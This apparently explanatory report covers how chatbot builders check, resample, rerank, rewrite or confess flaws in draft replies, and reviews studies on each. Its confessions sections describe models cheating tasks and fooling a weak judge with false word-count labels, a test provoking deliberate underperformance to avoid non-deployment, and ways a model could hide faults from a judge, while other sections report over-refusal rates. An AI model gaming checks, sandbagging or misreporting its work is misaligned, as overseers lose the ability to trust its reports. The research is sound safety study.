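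The threshold therefore has to suit the action. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a tool that predicts which answers from a clinical language model are likely to be rejected. For withholding answers, the researchers chose a threshold with a precision of 0.88, which raised only three false alarms in the test set. An unnecessary warning inconveniences the user little, so for adding warnings they chose thresholds that caught 94 to 99 percent of the bad answers.

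Moving the threshold has little effect if the scores hardly vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard that reasons before giving its verdict scored 99.8 percent of texts almost exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1 percent of harmless texts, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

### Resampling and its ceiling

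The simplest action is to resample until the checker accepts a draft. Let p be the base rate, t the recall and f the false alarm rate. A new draft is both flawed and accepted with probability p(1 − t), and both sound and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The share of accepted replies that are still flawed is therefore

p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the example, the share of flawed replies falls from 5 percent to 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.855), or 1.4 percent. The checker accepts 86.75 percent of drafts, so the chatbot writes an average of 1 / 0.8675 = 1.15 drafts per reply, about 15 percent more than it would without the check.

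The result is much worse on a prompt that reliably provokes the flaw. Suppose a shop's chatbot has said that the shop closes at six, and the customer asks, "You're open until eight tonight, right?" If the chatbot agrees in 90 percent of its drafts, the share of accepted replies that are still flawed is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.09), or 71 percent. The checker is as accurate as before, but few of the drafts are sound.

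Writing more drafts cannot raise this ceiling. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the chance of sending a correct answer when the system may write at most N drafts. It is the share of accepted drafts that are correct, multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one. For the customer's question, that gives

0.286 × (1 − 0.685ᴺ)

The chance of a sound reply is 19 percent with three drafts and 28 percent with ten, and it never exceeds 28.6 percent.

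Real traffic mixes easy and difficult prompts, and an average base rate doesn't show the difference. Suppose one prompt in 20 produces the flaw in 90 percent of drafts and the rest produce it in 0.5 percent. The overall base rate is still 5 percent, but resampling now leaves 3.7 percent of replies flawed instead of 1.4 percent. Nearly all the flawed replies are to difficult prompts.

In this mixture, 1.4 percent of the replies accepted on the first draft are flawed, compared with 8 percent on the second, 32 percent on the third and 60 percent on the fourth. Each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is difficult, and after three rejections the probability is 94 percent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same pattern in computer programs, where those that took more attempts to pass a set of tests were more often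 wrong. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation, and for some weak models it was zero. A chatbot should therefore try one or two more drafts and then do something else.

### Why similar drafts make matters worse

The formula treats every draft and every verdict on the same prompt as independent. If the second draft only rewords the first, it probably has the same flaw, and a checker that missed the flaw once will probably miss it again. In Iyengar's mathematics example, Llama-3-8B solved problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would include a correct answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

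Checkers also share mistakes. On another set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Taking a majority vote can then increase the share of accepted drafts that are flawed. For example, if one judge accepts 90 percent of sound drafts and 25 percent of flawed ones, while the majority of several judges accepts 95 and 30 percent, the vote accepts slightly more sound drafts but a fifth more flawed ones. Iyengar found that extra judges reduced precision in this way on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

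False alarms can also persist across drafts. A nurse might ask about overdose thresholds, a subject on which the checker flags 90 percent of sound answers and 75 percent of flawed ones. If 5 percent of drafts are flawed, the chatbot will need about nine drafts on average to get one that passes, and 12 percent of the accepted answers will be flawed, compared with 5 percent without the check.

Drafts from one model tend to be alike. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used 23 models to generate 50 replies per model to each of 390 open-ended prompts. Replies from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for replies from different models and 0.657 for answers by different people. Switching models therefore gives more variety than asking the same one again.

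Some of this similarity comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of reply pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. But models do converge on the same ideas, and 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors for time involved a river. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. A system that resamples should therefore change the prompt between attempts, for example by adding the reason for the flag.

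### Reranking

Reranking picks the draft with the best checker score instead of applying a single cut-off, so its success depends on how reliable the top scores are. Iyengar shows that as the number of drafts grows, the chance of sending a correct one approaches the share of correct drafts among those with the top score. This limit explains why people in the DECODE study still found many contradictions after reranking.

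Reranking also fails when every draft is flawed, because no checker can pick a good one. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) tested this in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* with questions such as "Aren't you in South Carolina?" after the chatbot had said it was in North Carolina. They had five models each generate ten candidate answers per question. All ten contradicted the earlier statement for about 8 percent of such questions with the best model and 25 percent with the worst.

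Sampling the candidates at random instead of using beam search nearly eliminated these hopeless lists, which fell from 23 percent to less than 1 percent for the largest model. But in the remaining lists, the share of contradictory candidates rose from 26 to 54 percent. This gives an imperfect checker more contradictory candidates to miss, although a perfect one would benefit from the added variety. A system that reranks should therefore set a minimum score and take another action when no candidate reaches it.

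### SafeConv and rewriting the flawed passage

Often only a few words of a draft are wrong. *SafeConv* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset from Soochow University and Tencent for training a system to find and replace those words. In one example, a user wants to punch Bill for eating a donut. The chatbot calls the user a fool and adds that there is no need to go to war over something so trivial. The rewritten reply calls the user too impulsive instead of a fool and keeps the sensible advice. The usual alternative at the time was a stock reply that changed the subject, in this example to cats.

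The team collected 160,000 exchanges from Chinese social media. Three annotators independently labelled each one as safe or unsafe, marked the unsafe words and wrote a safe alternative. The team counted a response as unsafe if any of the three labelled it unsafe, which gave 26,847 unsafe responses. Some contained an insult. Others were unsafe only in context, such as agreement with a harmful suggestion, and in these the annotators usually marked a whole clause or sentence.

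The researchers trained three models on this data. The first, a checker, had a precision of 77.9 percent and a recall of 71.7 percent. The second, a tagger, marked the unsafe words. To test whether those words had caused the flag, the team hid them from the checker and ran it again on 1,988 flagged responses. The checker now accepted 85.8 percent of the responses, compared with 96.7 percent when the team hid the words that people had marked.

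The third model rewrote the whole response, using the user's message as context. The team tested it on four chatbots, with 14,632 prompts chosen to provoke unsafe replies. The checker flagged 440 to 503 replies per chatbot before rewriting and 60 to 68 percent fewer afterward. The team then trained the rewriter further, rewarding it when the checker classified its output as safe, and the reduction grew to between 80 and 86 percent.

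These figures come from the same checker that selected the replies for rewriting, and the team had also used its scores to train the second rewriter. They therefore asked five people to judge 100 replies that the checker had counted as repaired. The judges considered 92.6 percent of the originals unsafe, compared with 36.5 percent of the first rewriter's versions and 9.7 percent of the further-trained rewriter's. Training on the checker's score improved the rewrites, but the checker greatly overstated the first rewriter's success. It counted about 64 percent of the flagged replies as repaired, but if more than a third of those were still unsafe, the true figure was closer to 41 percent.

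The first rewriter left the replies' fluency and coherence almost unchanged and slightly lowered their informativeness, from 2.85 to 2.75 out of 5. A version that was given only the reply, without the context, left between 38 and 95 more unsafe replies per chatbot. In some failures, the rewriter copied the original reply. In others, it removed the wrong amount of text, turning "He is such a stupid person" into "He is such a person", which is still an insult.

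Zhang and colleagues preferred rewriting to resampling because some prompts could make a chatbot produce unsafe drafts endlessly. They did not compare the two in an experiment, and they argued against the stock reply without testing it. Rewriting also suits some flaws better than others. An insult appears at a specific place in the text, but when a reply lacks sympathy for a widow, the rewriter needs a description of what is missing. To fix a contradiction, it needs the earlier statement and some evidence of which statement is true. To fix a loop, it is usually enough to cut the repeated text and regenerate from that point.

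### Newer evidence on rewriting

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared resampling and rewriting directly. Their system scores replies on eight criteria, including safety, fairness and reliability. They took 426 replies by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that scored below 7 out of 10, and gave each method up to three attempts to raise the score above 7. Nearly all replies failed three of the criteria whatever the system did, so the table also shows results for the other five. GPT-5.2 rated the usefulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The flagged replies averaged 4.70 before resampling or rewriting.

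| Action | Passed, eight criteria (%) | Passed, five criteria (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draft, no feedback | 49.1 | 79.8 | 4.74 |
| Same model revises, with feedback | 60.3 | 86.6 | 4.78 |
| Separate model rewrites, with feedback | 96.9 | 96.9 | 3.65 |

The separate model passed most often but made the replies much less useful. Its instructions required it to satisfy all eight criteria, so its replies were partly tailored to the test. The evaluator that flagged the replies also judged the repairs. Having the same model revise its reply looks like the better compromise, though it beats writing a new draft by only about seven points on the five criteria. Revision can also make a reply worse, as it did for 21 of the 169 replies that the model failed to repair. The system should therefore check the revision too and be able to discard it.

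Rewriting can also replace refusals. For *CR4T*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,052 replies from four models, mostly to prompts about risks to teenagers. Only 1.2 percent were unsafe, but 11.7 percent were refusals, which can leave a teenager without needed help. Rewriting both kinds as age-appropriate guidance reduced unsafe replies to 0.4 percent and refusals to 3.8 percent. This worked better than rewriting every reply, which left 0.7 percent unsafe and 9.1 percent refusals because replies from two of the models became refusals more often.

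The success rate varied from 34 percent of flagged replies for Llama-3.1-8B to 96 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, so a rewriter that works for one chatbot may do badly with another. All these results come from automatic classifiers and language model judges, and SafeConv gives reason to expect that people would find more flaws.

### Stock replies, refusals and warnings

People can review a stock reply before users see it, so it cannot introduce a new insult or a wrong closing time. It can still be insensitive in some contexts. "How about we talk about cats?" is harmless after a quarrel over a donut but hurtful after news of a death. A builder therefore needs several stock replies for different situations, and should use them only when new drafts and rewriting have failed.

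*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users escalate or stop interacting. It recommends acknowledging the user's position and offering a next step. The system should also run its repetition check on stock replies, including refusals, which a builder might otherwise exempt because they are already approved.

The way a chatbot declines a request affects how users rate its reply. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people 3,840 replies to requests that might be harmful. Some replies refused flatly, and others gave a reason, offered a related topic, gave general information without usable details, or complied fully. People reacted worst to flat refusals. Replies with general information lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities less than half as much as flat refusals did.

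The study used single exchanges with prewritten replies, and all participants were in the United States. Participants preferred full compliance even when the study had assigned them a malicious purpose, so user satisfaction can't be the only goal. The general replies were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything had been left out. A chatbot can give the same information and say what it has left out, though the study does not show how users would react.

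OpenAI has trained its models to decline in a similar way. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two otherwise identical models. One was trained to comply or refuse, and the other to give as much help as the safety policy allowed. Human reviewers judged 90 percent of the second model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the first's. They found the second more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. The study tested a change in training rather than a check on drafts, but a rewriter can apply the same principle by keeping the harmless part of a flagged draft and explaining what it can't provide.

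The remaining option is to send the draft with a warning. This works for a possible contradiction about opening hours, because the customer can phone the shop to check, but not for an insensitive remark, which hurts the user even with a warning. At a precision of 28 percent, most warnings would also be about sound replies, and users would learn to ignore them. Instead of giving a general warning, the chatbot can admit the specific flaw.

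### Testing whether the check helps

A test needs a random sample of natural conversations from the service, because only these show the base rate and the checker's precision in use. But flawed drafts are rare in such a sample. If 5 percent of drafts are flawed, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50, and a measured recall of 75 percent could easily be wrong by 12 points in either direction. A balanced set, half flawed and half sound, provides enough flawed drafts to compare checkers with a smaller sample. The builder should then confirm the result on natural conversations, where the flaws may be harder to notice.

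People have to read unflagged drafts as well as flagged ones to find the flaws the checker missed. In the opening example, 1.4 percent of unflagged drafts are flawed, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain about 14 flawed drafts. Readers should see the conversation but not the checker's verdict, which might influence them.

As DECODE and SafeConv showed, the checker that filters the drafts must not also grade the result. If people cannot read enough replies, a different checker can grade the rest, provided the builder has compared its grades with theirs. OpenAI's study is a useful example. Automatic graders scored replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, and three to five people independently compared the models' replies to 2,000 of those prompts. They saw the replies in random order and did not know which model had written each one. They judged safety by their own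 standards because they did not see OpenAI's policy.

The most important comparison is between replies with the check and replies without it. The system sends unflagged drafts unchanged, so the first replies can differ only where the checker raised a flag. The builder can save each flagged draft with its replacement and have people judge both. Suppose that among the 133 flagged drafts, the system repairs 25 of the 38 flawed ones and spoils 5 of the 95 sound ones. The number of flawed replies per 1,000 then falls from 50 to 30. Counting only the repairs would overstate this drop as 25 instead of 20.

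Readers should also compare how useful the two replies are, because a sound answer may have become vague without containing any flaw. A changed reply also affects what the user writes next, so saved pairs of replies cannot show the check's effect on a whole conversation. To measure that effect, the builder has to turn the check off in some randomly chosen conversations and compare complaints, abandoned conversations and waiting times with those in the rest. If flawed replies would be too dangerous to send to real users, other people can play the users instead.

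It is also useful to compare a chatbot that checks its replies with a stronger model that doesn't. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they were resampled. A builder may get better replies by paying for a stronger model instead of extra drafts and checks.

### Signs that a check is failing

A checker that worked in testing can stop working after an update to the chatbot. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied linear classifiers that flag harmful prompts by reading a model's hidden states. They set the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the classifier or threshold. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In one other case it fell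 by at least half, so the classifier was more permissive than intended.

A builder who checked only how well the classifiers ranked prompts would have missed the problem, because the chance that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one changed by less than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. To fix this, Shire and Kim keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again after each update and reset the threshold, which restored the intended false alarm rate in all nine cases in the first part of their study. To adapt this to a checker of drafts, a builder would keep harmless conversations, have the updated chatbot answer them, and ask people to confirm that the answers are sound.

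Between updates, the builder can look for problems in the system's records. A sudden change in the share of flagged drafts means that the chatbot, the users or the checker has changed, and someone should read a sample to find out which. A rise in the average number of drafts per reply, from 1.15 to 1.5 for example, suggests that more prompts are leading to flawed drafts or that false alarms have increased. If flags become rarer while users complain as often as before, the chatbot may have started to make mistakes that the checker can't detect. The builder should also compare false alarm rates across subjects and dialects, because the average can stay steady while the system keeps replacing good replies to one group of users.

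## Whether admitting a flaw is easier than repairing it

When a chatbot cannot write a sound reply, it may still be able to say what is wrong with the one it has. This fallback works only if models admit flaws more reliably than they repair them. Experiments disagree on whether they do, partly because "self-correction" covers four abilities. Suppose a shop's chatbot has told a customer that the shop closes at six and then drafts "Yes, we're open until eight." The model notices the flaw if it judges that something in the draft is wrong, and locates it if it identifies the contradiction between the two times. It admits the flaw if it states it to the customer or to the software that handles the draft, and repairs it if it writes a reply without the contradiction.

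Noticing a mistake, admitting it and correcting it are separate abilities. A model can apologise without noticing a mistake, and it can reach the right answer by starting again without finding what went wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on false statements in a model's reasoning, models often recalculated the right answer without ever mentioning that the statement was wrong.

### Why an error is easier to point out than to avoid

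*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) argues that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, because checking a solution often takes less work than finding one. In one of its tests, a model had to decide which of nine variables were true so that every condition on a list held. One condition required that *g* be false, *f* be true or *a* be true, but the model had made *g* true and the other two false. Pointing to that condition is enough to prove the answer wrong. Repairing the answer takes more work, because making *a* true might break another condition that requires it to be false.

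The advantage of admitting a flaw over repairing it is much smaller in arithmetic. When the answer to 505,579 + 900,050 was 1,505,629, the right criticism was that the first 5 should be a 4, which already gives the correction. The advantage therefore shrinks as the criticism includes more of the repair.

The main experiment used summaries. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about a passage, judge whether an answer had a flaw, describe the flaw and write a better answer. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that it should mention the setting is a video game, and the revised summary named Minecraft.

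Paid readers then looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, either alone or with up to eight criticisms written by the model. They found flaws in 54 percent of the model's own summaries alone and in 78 percent with the criticisms. Some readers might have accepted false criticisms, so the team also had people write summaries and hide a flaw in them. Readers found that flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent with the model's help. The people who had hidden the flaws judged about the same share of the readers' criticisms valid in both cases, 73 and 71 percent.

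The model could therefore point out flaws in its own writing that people had overlooked. But most of its criticisms were about missing details, and people's criticisms were still more helpful.

Describing a flaw helped less with fixing it. The larger models improved their summaries when they picked the most promising of several criticisms and revised in response to it. Small models hardly improved theirs. Revising several times without any criticism and keeping the best version seemed to work at least as well.

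Saunders and colleagues also compared noticing a flaw with describing it. They generated two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, people judged how serious each criticism was, and the team kept the answer with the less serious one. For summaries, the first method chose better answers, even with larger models. The models were better at telling which answer was worse than at explaining why. One possible reason is that a model can recognise the style of a writer whose answers tend to be weak without identifying what is wrong with a particular answer. The criticisms worked better on addition and a reading test.

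A chatbot's score for a draft reply can be informative even when the model cannot explain it. A builder who flags only the drafts whose flaw the model can name will therefore miss some flaws that the scores reflect.

### OpenAI's confessions

The models in that study learned to criticise by imitating people. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model directly for admissions. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a report on the answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, along with whether the answer met each of them and anything it was unsure about. A second model, the judge, scores the report for honesty and completeness.

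The report's score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. The report only has to be honest, while the answer has to meet many demands, such as correctness, style and helpfulness, and a model can learn to appear to meet them without doing so.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to win. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. It has a 10 percent chance of solving the task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests with a trick, so cheating pays better. In the report, the choice is different. Let h be the chance that the judge believes a false denial, and v the chance that it accepts a true admission. Honesty pays better whenever

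v > h

Even if a denial works half the time, admitting the flaw is the better choice as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. The judge should be easy to convince, because the model can show exactly how it cheated. The judge then has to check only that one fault, whereas finding every possible fault in the answer could be as hard as the task itself.

The same inequality shows where the method may fail. Suppose the judge would miss a subtle fault 98 percent of the time if the report left it out, but would understand and accept a complicated admission of it only 90 percent of the time. The model then does better by leaving the fault out. It could also list a few trivial faults to make the report look thorough. Although the judge can easily verify the faults a report admits, checking that there are no others is as hard as verifying the answer itself.

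### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a judge that was easy to fool. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" after the first sentence, which has 11 words in the published English translation, and labelled later sentences in the same way. These labels could convince the judge that the letter followed the rule.

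As training went on, the model learned more of these tricks and the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the rule. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly 100 percent of its failures. In its report on the chef's letter, it wrote that it had labelled the sentences but that the first did not appear to have 12 words.

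This is the best evidence that admission can be easier than repair, because the same model kept failing at a task while becoming almost perfect at admitting the failure. Barak and colleagues report that its confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had followed the rule, so it was not confessing every time. But word counts suit the method unusually well. The rule is explicit and can be checked by counting, unlike whether a reply is tactful, and counting the words in a finished sentence is easier than planning a sentence of exactly 12 words.

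### How often confessions fail

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. Because this is a share of all replies rather than of flawed ones, it can be compared with a checker's recall only if we know how often the model broke an instruction. If half of the replies did, the model confessed to 91 percent of them, but if only one in ten did, it confessed to 56 percent.

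Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because it seldom accused itself falsely even before training. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say it had failed and less likely to say it was unsure. The training may have made the model check its answers more thoroughly rather than made it more honest. Either change would help a builder, but thoroughness would not help with a model that had a reason to hide something.

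Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. In this test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline reports in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why.

Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This matters more for a chatbot, whose contradictions and tactless remarks are mostly mistakes of this kind. A model that cheats deliberately has evidence of the cheating, but a shop's chatbot that has lost track of an earlier answer has no evidence that it has contradicted itself. A chatbot would therefore probably confess to a smaller share of these mistakes than OpenAI's model did of its deliberate tricks.

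Confessions also come after the answer, and OpenAI presents them as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. A builder can still use them before sending by holding the draft until the confession is ready. This delays the reply, because the model has to write the confession too, and it may be longer than the reply. The builder should ask about the flaws that matter, for example by having the model list its earlier statements on the same subject. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but not to problems nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought can sometimes reveal those problems.

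The model writes the report in the same conversation as the answer, so it can also draw on the computations it made while answering. Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this helps. But Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient towards their own work when they judge it in the conversation where they produced it. Training on confessions might remove this leniency, but a builder who asks for a confession from a model without that training should expect it.

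### When noticing is the hard part

In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that telling models what was wrong with their replies helped a lot, which is evidence against the idea that models can notice their flaws but not repair them. They gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and a reply passed only if it satisfied every one. This standard is strict, since a reply with a 90 percent chance of satisfying each of ten questions, independently, would pass only 35 percent of the time.

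After the first reply, the models had up to four chances to improve it. In one version, they got no help. In another, they saw the whole checklist but not which items they had failed. In a third, each new request listed the items they had failed. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

| Model | First reply | Fifth, no help | Fifth, whole checklist | Fifth, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
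| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Without help, neither model improved much. The checklist raised their final scores by 43.6 and 44.5 points, so both could repair many of their replies when told what to look for. When the team revealed only half of the checklist, models repaired most of the faults that half covered but had trouble with the rest. Most models stopped revising on their own after three or four turns, although few of their replies would have passed.

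Small models had more trouble making repairs. Llama-3.1-8B passed only 30.1 percent of the time, even when the request named every failed item.

The gain from the checklists probably overstates how much of the models' difficulty lay in noticing flaws. For most problems, the team wrote the checklist from a reference answer, so an item can give away part of that answer. A law student who reads "Does the essay conclude that the contract is void?" learns the expected conclusion as well as where to look. The team also graded the replies with the same checklist, so a model could pass by satisfying the items one by one.

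One explanation could reconcile these results with OpenAI's. In the word-count experiment, the user stated the rule, and the model only had to compare its answer with it. In Lee and colleagues' test, the model had to infer what a good answer would contain, and it had already used its best guess in the first reply. If this explanation is right, a model will admit breaking a written rule more easily than it will fix the breach, but it will fix a breach of an unwritten expectation more easily than it will detect it. A builder can therefore make such breaches easier to detect by writing the expectation down.

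Models do sometimes improve their answers without such help. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of self-correction on seven sets of questions. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, raised average accuracy by between 1 and 8 points on five of the sets, and by 22 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA gain is suspicious because accuracy started at 18.6 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Some of it may have come from getting the models to give a usable answer at all.

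Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of six sets when the models had no outside tools. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which already does some self-checking because of its training, stayed close to its original level whichever method the team used. Asking a strong model to check itself again may therefore raise the cost with little benefit, unless the request includes new information.

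### Repairing an error without noticing it

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested separately whether models could notice, locate and repair errors. Three models each attempted 500 school mathematics problems, and Li kept the solutions with wrong answers. The models then judged whether these solutions were correct. In separate tests, the models tried to repair the solutions after a general request to check each step, after a hint about where the error was, or over up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

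| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired on request | Repaired with hint | Repaired in three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 | 114 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo detected 82 percent of its errors but repaired only 27 percent on request, which fits the idea that admitting a flaw is easier than repairing it. Claude 3 Haiku, however, labelled only 10 percent of its wrong solutions incorrect but repaired 29 percent. Li's explanation is that a model can solve the problem again by a different route without recognising the old mistake. Resampling a chatbot's reply works in much the same way.

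The 82 percent is less impressive than it looks because Li asked the models to judge only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100 percent. The repair tests also used only wrong solutions, so they do not show how many correct answers the models would have spoiled. The three-round figures give the best rate reached in any round, but a chatbot without the correct answers could not tell which round that was.

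Hints lowered the number of repairs for two of the three models. Li concludes that they harmed all three, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8. The models generated the hints themselves, and a wrong hint directed the model to a sound step and left the real error uncorrected. A builder who has a chatbot locate its own contradictions can avoid some of these mistakes by requiring it to quote the earlier statement. A simple text search can then confirm that the statement exists before the system passes it on for repair.

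Li also argues that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which they cannot easily repair. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of 30 errors, which is consistent with a true rate of 6 to 35 percent, so it may be no worse at repair than the others. The evidence also relies on the models' classifications of their own errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. Separating the abilities is more useful than the percentages, because anyone can repeat the test on a newer model.

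### Empty apologies and silent obstacles

Many chatbots apologise when a user challenges them, whether or not they were wrong. Such an apology looks like an admission but carries almost no information. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's replies are flawed, and when someone asks "Are you sure?", it apologises for 98 percent of the flawed ones and 90 percent of the sound ones. The odds that a reply is flawed, given an apology, are

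(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.98 / 0.90) = 0.057

After the apology, the probability that the reply was flawed is 5.4 percent, barely higher than before. An apology is informative only if the chatbot does not also apologize for sound replies. A test of admissions therefore has to include challenges to sound replies.

An admission is more informative when it names the flaw, because someone can then check it. A program can compare "I said six earlier and eight just now" with the conversation to see whether it is true, but "I'm sorry for the confusion" contains no claim that could be false.

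Even a specific and convincing criticism may not lead to a better reply. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train models to criticise replies. The first rewarded criticisms that a judge preferred to others. The second gave each criticism to the model that had written the reply, collected five revisions, and rewarded the criticism based only on how many of those revisions a judge preferred to the original reply.

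With Llama-3-8B as the critic, GPT-4 preferred the revised reply 75.8 percent of the time before any training, counting ties as half. Training on preferred criticisms lowered this to 72.9 percent, while training on the resulting revisions raised it to 84.3 percent. The gap was wider in conversation, at 68.7 percent after training on criticisms and 87.0 percent after training on revisions. The models are old and another model judged the results, but they suggest that builders can better judge a criticism meant to guide a rewrite by whether the reply improves than by how perceptive the criticism sounds.

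A chatbot can also fail by not mentioning a problem. For example, a shop's chatbot might fail to load the page of opening hours and guess "eight". If the software returned an error message, the model could have told the customer that the page hadn't loaded, which the customer needed to know.

The builder can instruct the chatbot to say when a lookup fails. Having the software also record the failure is safer, because the check then does not depend on the model mentioning it.

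### Loops, contradictions and insensitive remarks

No single experiment has compared the four abilities across the three flaws, but separate findings, taken together, suggest that each flaw is difficult at a different point.

A loop is easy to notice but hard for the model to leave. When the Gemma model wrote "I am looping", the admission did not help because it left all the earlier copies of the repeated text in place. Software can end the loop by deleting the copies and regenerating, whether or not the model admits to looping.

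A contradiction is easy to admit once the checker has found it. The model can quote the two conflicting statements, and a reader can verify the conflict without knowing anything about the subject. Repairing the contradiction is harder because the model also has to determine which statement is right. For a fact such as opening hours, that takes a reliable source.

When no source is available, a chatbot can repair a flaw by admitting it. For example, it could say, "I told you earlier that we close at six, but I can't confirm that, so please call before you come." This acknowledges any conflict with the earlier reply and gives the customer a way to find out the closing time. Repeating "six" would be consistent but might be wrong, and declining to answer would leave the customer relying on the earlier reply.

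Of the three flaws, insensitivity is the hardest to notice and often the easiest to repair. "Enjoy having the place to yourself!" looks fine until the checker connects it with the fact that the user's husband has just moved into a care home. After that, most current models could write something kinder, such as "That must be a hard evening. Is anyone around to keep you company?" SafeConv's rewriter gives some support for the claim about repair, although its examples were mostly insults and agreement with harmful statements, not tactless remarks to grieving people.

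Rewording is not always enough to repair an insensitive reply. If a user asks whether an earlier diagnosis might have saved her father, and the honest answer is yes, gentler wording can soften the answer, but removing everything painful may make it false. Repairing such a reply means choosing how much to say and when, which may be as hard as noticing the problem.

### Who needs to hear the admission

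A chatbot can admit a flaw in its draft to its own software or to the user. The software can pass a blunt report, such as "the draft treats the move to the care home as good news", to a rewriter and then discard it. The user never saw the draft and gains nothing from hearing that it was tactless. Telling her would hurt her with the remark that the check had kept from her.

When a flawed reply has already reached the user, she needs the chatbot to admit the mistake, and correcting it silently is harmful. If the chatbot told a customer "six" yesterday and correctly writes "eight" today, the customer has two answers and no way to choose between them. A checker that only compares the draft with the facts would approve the new reply because it is true. The system should also look for such corrections and make sure that the reply mentions the earlier mistake.

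How people react when a chatbot admits flaws affects whether developers will keep the admissions. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, readers rated the same model's summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average when they saw no criticisms and 4.9 when they did, so hearing about the flaws lowered their opinion of its work. That is a sensible reaction to true criticisms, and unlike ordinary users, these readers had the job of looking for flaws. But if a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, staying quiet about mistakes may earn it a higher score than admitting them. OpenAI's method avoids this by never letting the confession affect the reward for the answer.

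Admitting a flaw that doesn't exist has drawbacks too. A builder should therefore require stronger evidence for telling the user about a flaw than for writing another draft, since the user never sees a wasted draft.

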